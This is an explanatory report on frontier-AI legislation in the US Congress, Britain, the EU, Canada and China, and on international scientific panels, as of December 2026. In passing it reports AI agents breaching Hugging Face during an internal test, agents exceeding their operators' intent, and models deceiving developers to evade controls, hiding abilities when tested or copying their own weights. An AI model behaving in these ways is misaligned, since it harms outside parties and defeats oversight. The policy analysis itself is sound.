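AI companies would prefer a single national rule. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest state's rules can in practice apply nationwide. The danger is that Congress could replace working state laws with a weaker federal one and then not return to the subject for years.

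In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act in a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. Roll Call (2026) reported that, for three years, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier AI.

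The federal replacement was stricter than state law in some ways and looser in others. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than those in California and New York because it did not require that anyone be harmed. But the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which both states cover. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its override of state laws would make it harmful on balance.

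On July 23, the two sponsors and four more members from both parties introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, developers' duties varied with their size and included independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, said it would still take precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, but would generally leave regulation of AI use to the states.

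In the Senate, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating separately. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the government could also block unsafe models under the draft, but the draft would override state AI laws.

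On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in sending Senate leaders a list of minimum conditions. They wanted the government to set binding standards, independent auditors to examine every developer, and states to remain free to go further. The talks stalled later that month. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

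### Three bills in December 2026

By early December, the leading proposals no longer overrode stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The first is a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now sponsors without Obernolte, though she says they are still talking. The second is the MONITOR Act, which California Democrat Adam Schiff introduced in the Senate on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The third is the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, from Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah.

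The table follows this comparison. A dash marks a point that it does not cover.

| | FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department; CAISI, the federal AI testing center, can set limits |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
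| Does release need approval? | No license and no binding federal safety standards | Yes, a license for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |
| Power to halt | Government can block dangerous models | Government can block dangerous models | Same, plus emergency orders to halt |
| Liability | — | — | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
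| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Start date | — | — | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |

Schiff's license is closest of the three to what Altman requested in 2023. Trahan's bill gives developers the most freedom to choose their own precautions, but an official who blocked a model under it could not cite a binding federal standard that the model had failed to meet.

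Under the SAFE draft, evaluators would test a model before the company uses it internally and again before its public release. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to address risks from internal use. A developer could use an unreleased model for months to write code and design its successor, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

The bills also differ on who should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiqued OpenAI's plan for federal rules, which relied on private assessors. It argued that government testers could be faster and more independent, since they would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover. But it also warned that a testing requirement is weak unless the agency behind it has enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. Private firms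 can pay more than the government, so they may find it easier to hire skilled testers, but they have a reason to go easy on developers who can take their business elsewhere.

If testing failed to prevent an attack, the SAFE draft's liability rules would let a company in Hugging Face's position seek compensation from the developer without showing that anyone had intended the attack. Two other Democrats announced proposals on the same day in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A House member proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat released a framework for catastrophic risks.

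The SAFE draft is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" and that Utah and other states would keep room for their own safeguards. Jacobs instead emphasized civil penalties and the emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

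### How SAFE could limit the growth of capabilities

The most unusual part of the SAFE draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models improve or on the resources used to build them.

A bound on capabilities would limit what models can do. For example, a company might agree that the longest software tasks each new model can complete will be no more than twice as long as those the previous model could. This addresses the danger directly, but the company learns what a model can do only after training it, and a model that recognizes it is being tested may hide some of its abilities.

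A bound on inputs would limit what goes into development, such as training compute or the share of chips a company spends on research, which Kokotajlo proposes cutting to 10 percent. Inspectors can count chips before a training run starts. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to a third of the previous year's level, a fixed cap would still allow the equivalent of threefold annual growth in compute, so CAISI would have to keep tightening it.

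The wording appears to let companies propose the numbers, so its effect would depend heavily on whether CAISI could reject lenient ones. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" at levels it specifies, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as the power to ban fully automated AI research. For instance, CAISI might require a person to approve every large experiment, which would help only if that person had enough time and knowledge to refuse.

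Most of these powers would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law. If the president signed it on July 1, 2027, which would be fast for Congress, they would begin on January 1, 2029. Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that companies will have fully automated AI research by then. The limits could therefore arrive after the process they are supposed to slow down. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders in the meantime, but these are better suited to a visibly dangerous model than to a steady acceleration in which no single step looks like an emergency.

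A delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators and write standards, and give companies time to comply. Courts might also strike down a hasty rule. But incident reporting needs much less preparation, and California already requires it, so Congress could start that part of the law earlier.

### Kill switches and a pause

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill on July 23, the same day as the original FRONTIER Act. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

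Russell asked for something similar in 2023, but he wanted particular events to trigger the switch, such as a system breaking into other computers. The Lieu-Moran bill leaves more to officials' judgment. Either version works best while a model runs on its developer's machines, and does little about a stolen copy or an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. Someone also has to notice the problem before the switch can be used.

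Bernie Sanders wants to stop development earlier. In September, he said that he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Solender reported. He was still urging Congress to do both after the November election, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

To write this into law, Congress would have to define which models are too advanced, decide what would end the pause, and find a test for superintelligence that works before anyone has built it. An American law would also leave foreign developers free to continue on their own chips. Supporters of the pause would need either an international agreement or an argument that a pause in the United States alone would do more good than harm.

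### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic has also been writing legislation. In October, Politico published a leaked draft that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. It would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

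The draft angered safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is under existing law. He also feared that passing a weak bill would use up the political opportunity for a stronger one. Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

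In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed stricter rules, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but would have developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period is aimed at automated AI research. It gives evaluators time to examine a model before that model's work shapes its successor. If a company produced a much stronger model twice a year, the waits would total four to six months a year. Progress would slow by less than that, because the company could keep working with its older models.

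David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry influencing its regulator for its own benefit. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a startup can, and a rule that slows everyone may protect the companies already ahead.

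Some features of the outline do not fit the charge well. Blocking risky training and delaying the use of stronger models would first restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. Congress can also exempt small developers, as the original FRONTIER Act did by putting its heaviest duties on the largest ones.

Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, as safety advocates believed it had in the October draft. A company may benefit from a mild federal law that reassures the public and prevents stricter rules. Lawmakers could address this problem better by having officials write the standards, stopping companies from choosing lenient auditors, and letting states set stricter rules than by exempting startups, which would not solve it.

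### The White House asks for auditors

The White House has acted ahead of Congress. Its SI Force, named after the administration's term for AI, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. They also write that Schiff's license would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. That approach differs considerably from the voluntary framework of June.

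No federal statute requires these audits. Companies may comply because they sell to the government or want to avoid a conflict with it, but this president or the next could drop the demand without anyone's approval. The auditors would also work for the companies they examine. A statute could give auditors a right to see internal records and require them to report serious findings to the government.

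### What a Democratic Congress could pass

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic chairs will then decide which bills get hearings and markups, and will be able to subpoena executives who decline to appear, as Altman did in September.

House Democrats may also take up Gallego's idea of a select committee on AI, which Lieu has suggested privately to party leaders. As of September, Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided. Some members disliked the idea because the panel might intrude on existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance. House select committees can usually investigate but not send bills to the floor. Unless the House gave this one more power, committees such as Energy and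 Commerce would still have to write the law.

In the Senate, Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60. Republicans Maloy, Moran, Obernolte and Hawley have all sponsored AI safety bills, though only Hawley is a senator. Public opinion may persuade other Republicans, since 91 percent of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek wanted safety guardrails for AI. But almost any of these bills could count as a guardrail, so the poll is weak evidence of support for a license or a limit on growth.

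Trump is the other obstacle. In September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", as Solender reported. But his officials now want external audits, and it would be awkward for him to veto a bill that required them. Audits and incident reports are therefore most likely to become law, especially if Congress attaches them to a bill it has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense authorization. A license would be harder to enact, and limits on capability growth would be harder still. To override a veto, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Without enough Republican votes, or a change of mind by Trump, the strongest provisions would have to wait until a new president takes office in January 2029.

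## How have parliaments outside the United States responded?

Legislators in other countries have heard many of the same warnings, but they have less power over the AI companies. The European Union has passed a law that binds developers of the most capable models. Britain's government promised one in 2024 but has not introduced it, and Canada's earlier bill lapsed. China regulates AI through ministries and technical standards, with little public questioning.

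| | Risks named | Who is heard | What has followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons; also jobs, privacy and discrimination | Former AI company staff, the companies, academics, officials | Critical committee reports, but no law on frontier models |
| European Union | Mainly safety and fundamental rights, with loss of control added for the largest models | Companies, campaigners, academics, national governments | A binding law, parts of which have been delayed |
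| Canada | Harmful or biased decisions by AI; superintelligence in later hearings | Academics, companies, civil society groups | The main bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| China | Mainly forbidden content and threats to social order; loss of control in official guidance | Ministries, companies and researchers, mostly in private | Binding rules for public AI services and voluntary guidance on wider risks |

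### The bill that Britain promised

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws. No bill followed, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 did give the government new powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but the government had not used them by October.

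British ministers have relied on the AI Security Institute, a state body founded in 2023 that tests models before and after release. Companies give it access voluntarily.

Members of Parliament (MPs) who want more than this have few ways to get it. A British government with a majority controls most of the House of Commons' time, so its opponents can rarely pass a bill without its help. MPs can question ministers, hold debates and investigate through cross-party select committees. Unlike a US congressional committee, a select committee cannot send a bill to the chamber. It publishes recommendations, and the government normally replies within two months but can reject all of them.

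### A statement and four debates

The campaign group ControlAI has tried to hold Labour to its promise. It briefs MPs and members of the House of Lords individually and asks them to support a short public statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligent systems as a danger to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported more than 100 signatories while Keir Starmer was still prime minister. By July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported more than 125.

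Fewer than a tenth of the members of the two Houses combined have signed ControlAI's statement. ControlAI chose whom to approach, so the list shows support across parties but doesn't measure opinion in Parliament as a whole. The wording is also broad enough to be signed by someone who wants companies to report accidents or someone who wants a complete ban on superintelligence.

At a debate on AI safety in December 2025, one MP doubted that AI companies were complying with international agreements and wanted Britain to work with the EU because "we have strength in numbers", according to the official record republished on Parallel Parliament (2025). In January 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and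 control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Three weeks later, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied, began with AI's potential benefits for science, public services and economic growth (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In June, Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked about a cross-sector AI bill, which would cover everyday uses as well as frontier models. All three Lords debates were of a kind that ends without a vote, so the government did not have to change its policy.

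### A ban, and a minister who thought there was one already

After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also questioned how Matt Clifford could chair a public research funding agency while working for Anthropic.

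In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on September 7 that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in several incidents over the summer, including one reported by the AI Security Institute. The institute had found that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The government responded by announcing a team to deal with such incidents, but it did not announce a new law.

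The next day, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. He used a procedure that gives an ordinary MP ten minutes to argue for a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, supported the bill in a letter to Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister. They also wanted him to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The government called the bill the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

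A British ban would have some practical effect, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the company's researchers can train models on computers abroad, and whether the ban covered that work would depend on how the law defined "development".

At the Labour Party conference, Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating. He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, since it lacked the data centers to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) explains that a developer who copies books without permission may have to pay the copyright owners, but that this is different from a prohibition on training. In the closest case so far, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its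 claim over the training of an image model because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety law. A company could legally build a dangerous model if it licensed all its training data, and it might be liable for a harmless model if it copied a single novel.

### Ten gaps

On October 13, the Commons business committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had to answer them immediately afterward, followed by the AI Security Institute and senior officials. This order made it harder for the companies to describe their precautions unchallenged. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said that officials admitted the government had not decided how or when to act (*House of Commons Committee opens major new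 inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The government cannot require access to a model before release, make companies report incidents, or stop them from deploying a dangerous system. Nobody has defined which risks are acceptable. Controls on training and on companies' internal use of models are inadequate, and so is protection for whistleblowers. Several of the American bills drafted by December address the same problems.

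The committee recommended a combination of targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It acknowledged that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a British order to withdraw one would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

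British legislators are still examining other AI harms as well as loss of control. The business committee questioned academics about AI and the workforce in April 2026 and ministers in July. Sobel also chairs Parliament's human rights committee, which called for a broad AI law and a single regulator six days after he introduced his ban (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them.

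On November 19, Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, led a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber. Sobel's bill had been due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, six days earlier, but Davies's description suggests that MPs never reached it.

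Burnham moved closer to the critics on November 30, when the chairs of the select committees questioned him. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He proposed four principles: human control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification, and using AI for good. The experts doing the independent verification might work inside the AI laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a bill.

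### The European Union's binding rules

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI by its use, an approach IBM later recommended to the US Senate, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the omission obvious. Parliament wanted developers to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, but it did not list loss of control.

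The EU's AI Act needed the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving foundation models to codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. Parliament's negotiators insisted on legal duties. The compromise reached that December applies the strictest duties to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The risks mentioned in the Act's explanatory text include models that copy themselves or train other models, and problems in keeping a model aligned with human intent.

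A code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into steps companies can follow. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part. Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess four risks: loss of control; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a model copies its own weights out of a company's systems, the company has five days to report it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

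Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to a draft of the code in March 2025 because it made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. The final version requires companies to consider whether such risks apply to their models, but only the four listed risks are automatically in scope. The code is better evidence than anything in the record of Congress that a focus on catastrophic risks can draw attention away from other harms, though other parts of the Act still protect fundamental rights.

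The EU has since delayed other parts of the AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. AI built into regulated products would have until August 2028. The Commission argued that the necessary technical standards were not ready. Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on the delay in May 2026. They kept the duties for general-purpose models, including the rules on loss of control, which already apply. The Commission's power to fine the developers of these models began in August 2026.

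The EU AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. How far it applies to models that a developer uses only in-house is open to dispute. This weakness also troubles American and British legislators.

### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems that could injure people, cause them economic loss or treat them unfairly. Critics complained that the bill left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations. The government offered amendments in 2023 to cover general-purpose models too. Bengio urged a House of Commons committee in February 2024 to pass the law soon. The bill died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, before the committee had finished its work.

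Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister that May. He emphasized economic growth more and said the government would not simply bring the old bill back. Parliamentary committees kept studying AI, and since 2025 witnesses at their hearings have raised the subject of superintelligence. A Canadian committee can ask the government to respond to its report within 120 days, but, as in Britain, the government does not have to follow its advice. The risk from AI was also less remote by autumn 2026, since Breese lists Canada among the countries where AI agents had reportedly attacked government bodies.

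### How China makes its rules

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, meets in full once a year, and its Standing Committee passes most laws. Neither holds televised hearings at which members challenge a chief executive. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. That October, the Standing Committee instead amended the Cybersecurity Law to support AI research and call for stronger monitoring of AI's risks.

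The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, writes most of the detailed rules. It publishes a draft, takes written comments and issues a final version. The comments can influence the final rules. The April 2023 draft on generative AI would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, issued in July, called instead for effective measures to improve the data, and exempted models that companies do not offer to the public. Technical committees of officials, companies and universities then write standards for testing models.

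In China, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot. This resembles in form the license Altman requested in 2023, but most of the 31 risks listed in the main standard behind it concern what a model might write, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The standard supports Clark's testimony that DeepSeek tested its models for conformity with Communist Party doctrine.

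China's national committee for cybersecurity standards addressed loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024. The framework warns that AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version in September 2025 gave more attention to preventing this. The first version had been public for nine months when Mahnken told a US House committee in June 2025 that he suspected no similar conversation about risk was happening in China.

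The framework is guidance, so a company can legally ignore it. Official statements can also be hard to interpret. At a conference in Shanghai in 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke of AI that would "always remain under human control", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). He may have been committing to strict safeguards or simply expressing confidence that the problem is manageable.

### National laws or an international agreement?

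British campaigners for a ban on superintelligence want both domestic rules and an international agreement. One sponsor of a bill on superintelligence conceded in PoliticsHome that the bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but said it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats". Lake wants ministers to introduce binding rules at home and use the G20 presidency to seek cooperation abroad. ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. These politicians consider an agreement essential because a British ban cannot stop a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

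The business committee includes a convention among its five approaches and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. Most of its November report is about what the government could do at home. ControlAI's statement, which has 125 signatories, likewise asks for regulation and does not mention a treaty.

The British government has used the international nature of the problem as a reason to wait. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said this in early December and added that acting alone might cut Britain off from the newest models. This is a reasonable worry about a strict license that no other country requires, since a company could decide that the British market is not worth the trouble. The worry is much less convincing for incident reporting, because developers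 already have to report serious incidents in California and the EU, and sending a similar report to London would take them little extra work.

The European Parliament relied more on the size of the EU's market. Companies that want to sell to its roughly 450 million people have a reason to accept EU rules, although some have delayed products in Europe. Canada has a much smaller market and, like Britain, can't make the United States or China sign an agreement. Both countries can still contribute research and bring governments together, as Britain did by hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023.

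## What can an international scientific panel do, and what have the panels found?

The summit that Britain hosted in 2023 also led to the first international scientific report on AI safety, and the UN has since set up its own standing panel. Neither has the power to regulate. Their usefulness depends on whether governments that disagree about AI will accept the same account of the evidence, as most governments eventually did on climate change.

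### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses published research for its 195 member governments but does no research of its own. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, who work unpaid. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees for expertise and for a balance of regions and genders. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 studies.

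Drafts go through three rounds of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment on the final draft of the summary. The authors must answer every comment, and the 2021 volume received about 78,000. Government delegates then meet the authors and approve the summary line by line, by consensus.

This gives the summary unusual authority, because a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, but governments can leave out findings they dislike. When governments approved one summary in 2014, they cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts stayed in the full report.

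But the IPCC process is slow. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a full cycle takes six to seven years. Approving the text has also become harder as climate change has become more political. An AI assessment begun on that schedule in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, would have come out around the time OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

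### Early proposals for AI

Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI, modeled on the IPCC, in December 2018. The United States resisted at first because it feared a burden on innovation. The result was a looser body, the Global Partnership on AI, which began in June 2020 with 15 members. The United States had joined by then, partly to counter China's influence. China never became a member. The partnership's experts wrote about topics such as data governance and the future of work, but did not regularly assess the whole field. In 2024, the partnership merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

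ChatGPT revived the idea of an AI panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for one. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did the same a month later. Two separate projects began that autumn.

### The International AI Safety Report

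At the November 2023 summit, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on the safety of advanced AI, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed to that edition. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated the members of an advisory panel, which commented on drafts but had no right to approve them.

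The Safety Report covers general-purpose AI and sorts its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as loss of jobs and privacy. The first edition reported broad agreement that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. Experts differed widely on how likely loss of control was within several years, with some considering it implausible and others likely.

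The second edition, published in February 2026, still judged that existing systems could not cause a lasting loss of control, but found them improving in relevant ways, such as working alone for longer. It also reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The breach of Hugging Face five months later does not contradict the judgment about loss of control, since people stopped the agents.

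### How the UN panel came about

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in October 2023. According to Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington, the body spent almost a year looking for gaps in international discussions and concluded that the discussions lacked a shared factual basis. In September 2024, it recommended a scientific panel, and member states agreed to create one that month.

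They then had to decide how much influence governments should have. An Oxford submission, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed a council of 40 member states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts. Oweke recalls that developing countries also wanted governments to help guide the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence it.

The richer countries largely prevailed. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. They may not assess military AI. The Assembly can decide at a 2027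 review whether the panel continues.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on August 26, 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. On February 12, 2026, it voted 117–2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, whom the UN had picked from more than 2,600 applicants. The United States asked for a recorded vote and, with Paraguay, voted against the list. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

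The American delegate called the panel and the UN's related dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that she also said AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate".

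The panel's terms forbid it even to recommend particular policies, so it cannot dictate anything. The American worry makes more sense as a prediction that other governments will base rules on the panel's findings. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) names two members from the United States despite Washington's vote: Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. China also has two members. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, whom its delegate linked to a state-owned bank.

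At their first meeting, on March 3, the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel had about three months to write a report for the Geneva dialogue in July.

### What the UN panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on July 1. Its members were most confident that AI's capabilities were growing. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models' scores rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. Agents outperformed human researchers on AI engineering tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on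 eight-hour tasks. The panel described such results as a lower bound on current capabilities because models had improved since the tests.

The panel was much less certain about jobs, and wrote that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about AI's effects on the labor market. It cited a decline of roughly 15 percent, relative to other workers, in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. The absolute fall in that group was 6 percent. The panel also cited the Danish finding of almost no effect, and took the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That inference is weak because the American study measured job losses among the young workers most at risk, while the Danish study measured average pay and hours, so the difference could come from what the researchers measured.

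The economic forecasts in the report vary widely. One conservative forecast is that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel explained that in a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, most of the disagreement was about how labor markets would absorb AI, and little was about how fast AI would advance.

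The panel warned that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations, and that companion chatbots collect especially sensitive information. It called the constant collection and reuse of data a "formidable challenge" to the right to privacy, but did not estimate how many people this affects. Some of its proposals would make the problem harder. For example, it wanted developers to track how models behave after release, which involves analyzing people's conversations, and it acknowledged that no common standard exists for doing so privately.

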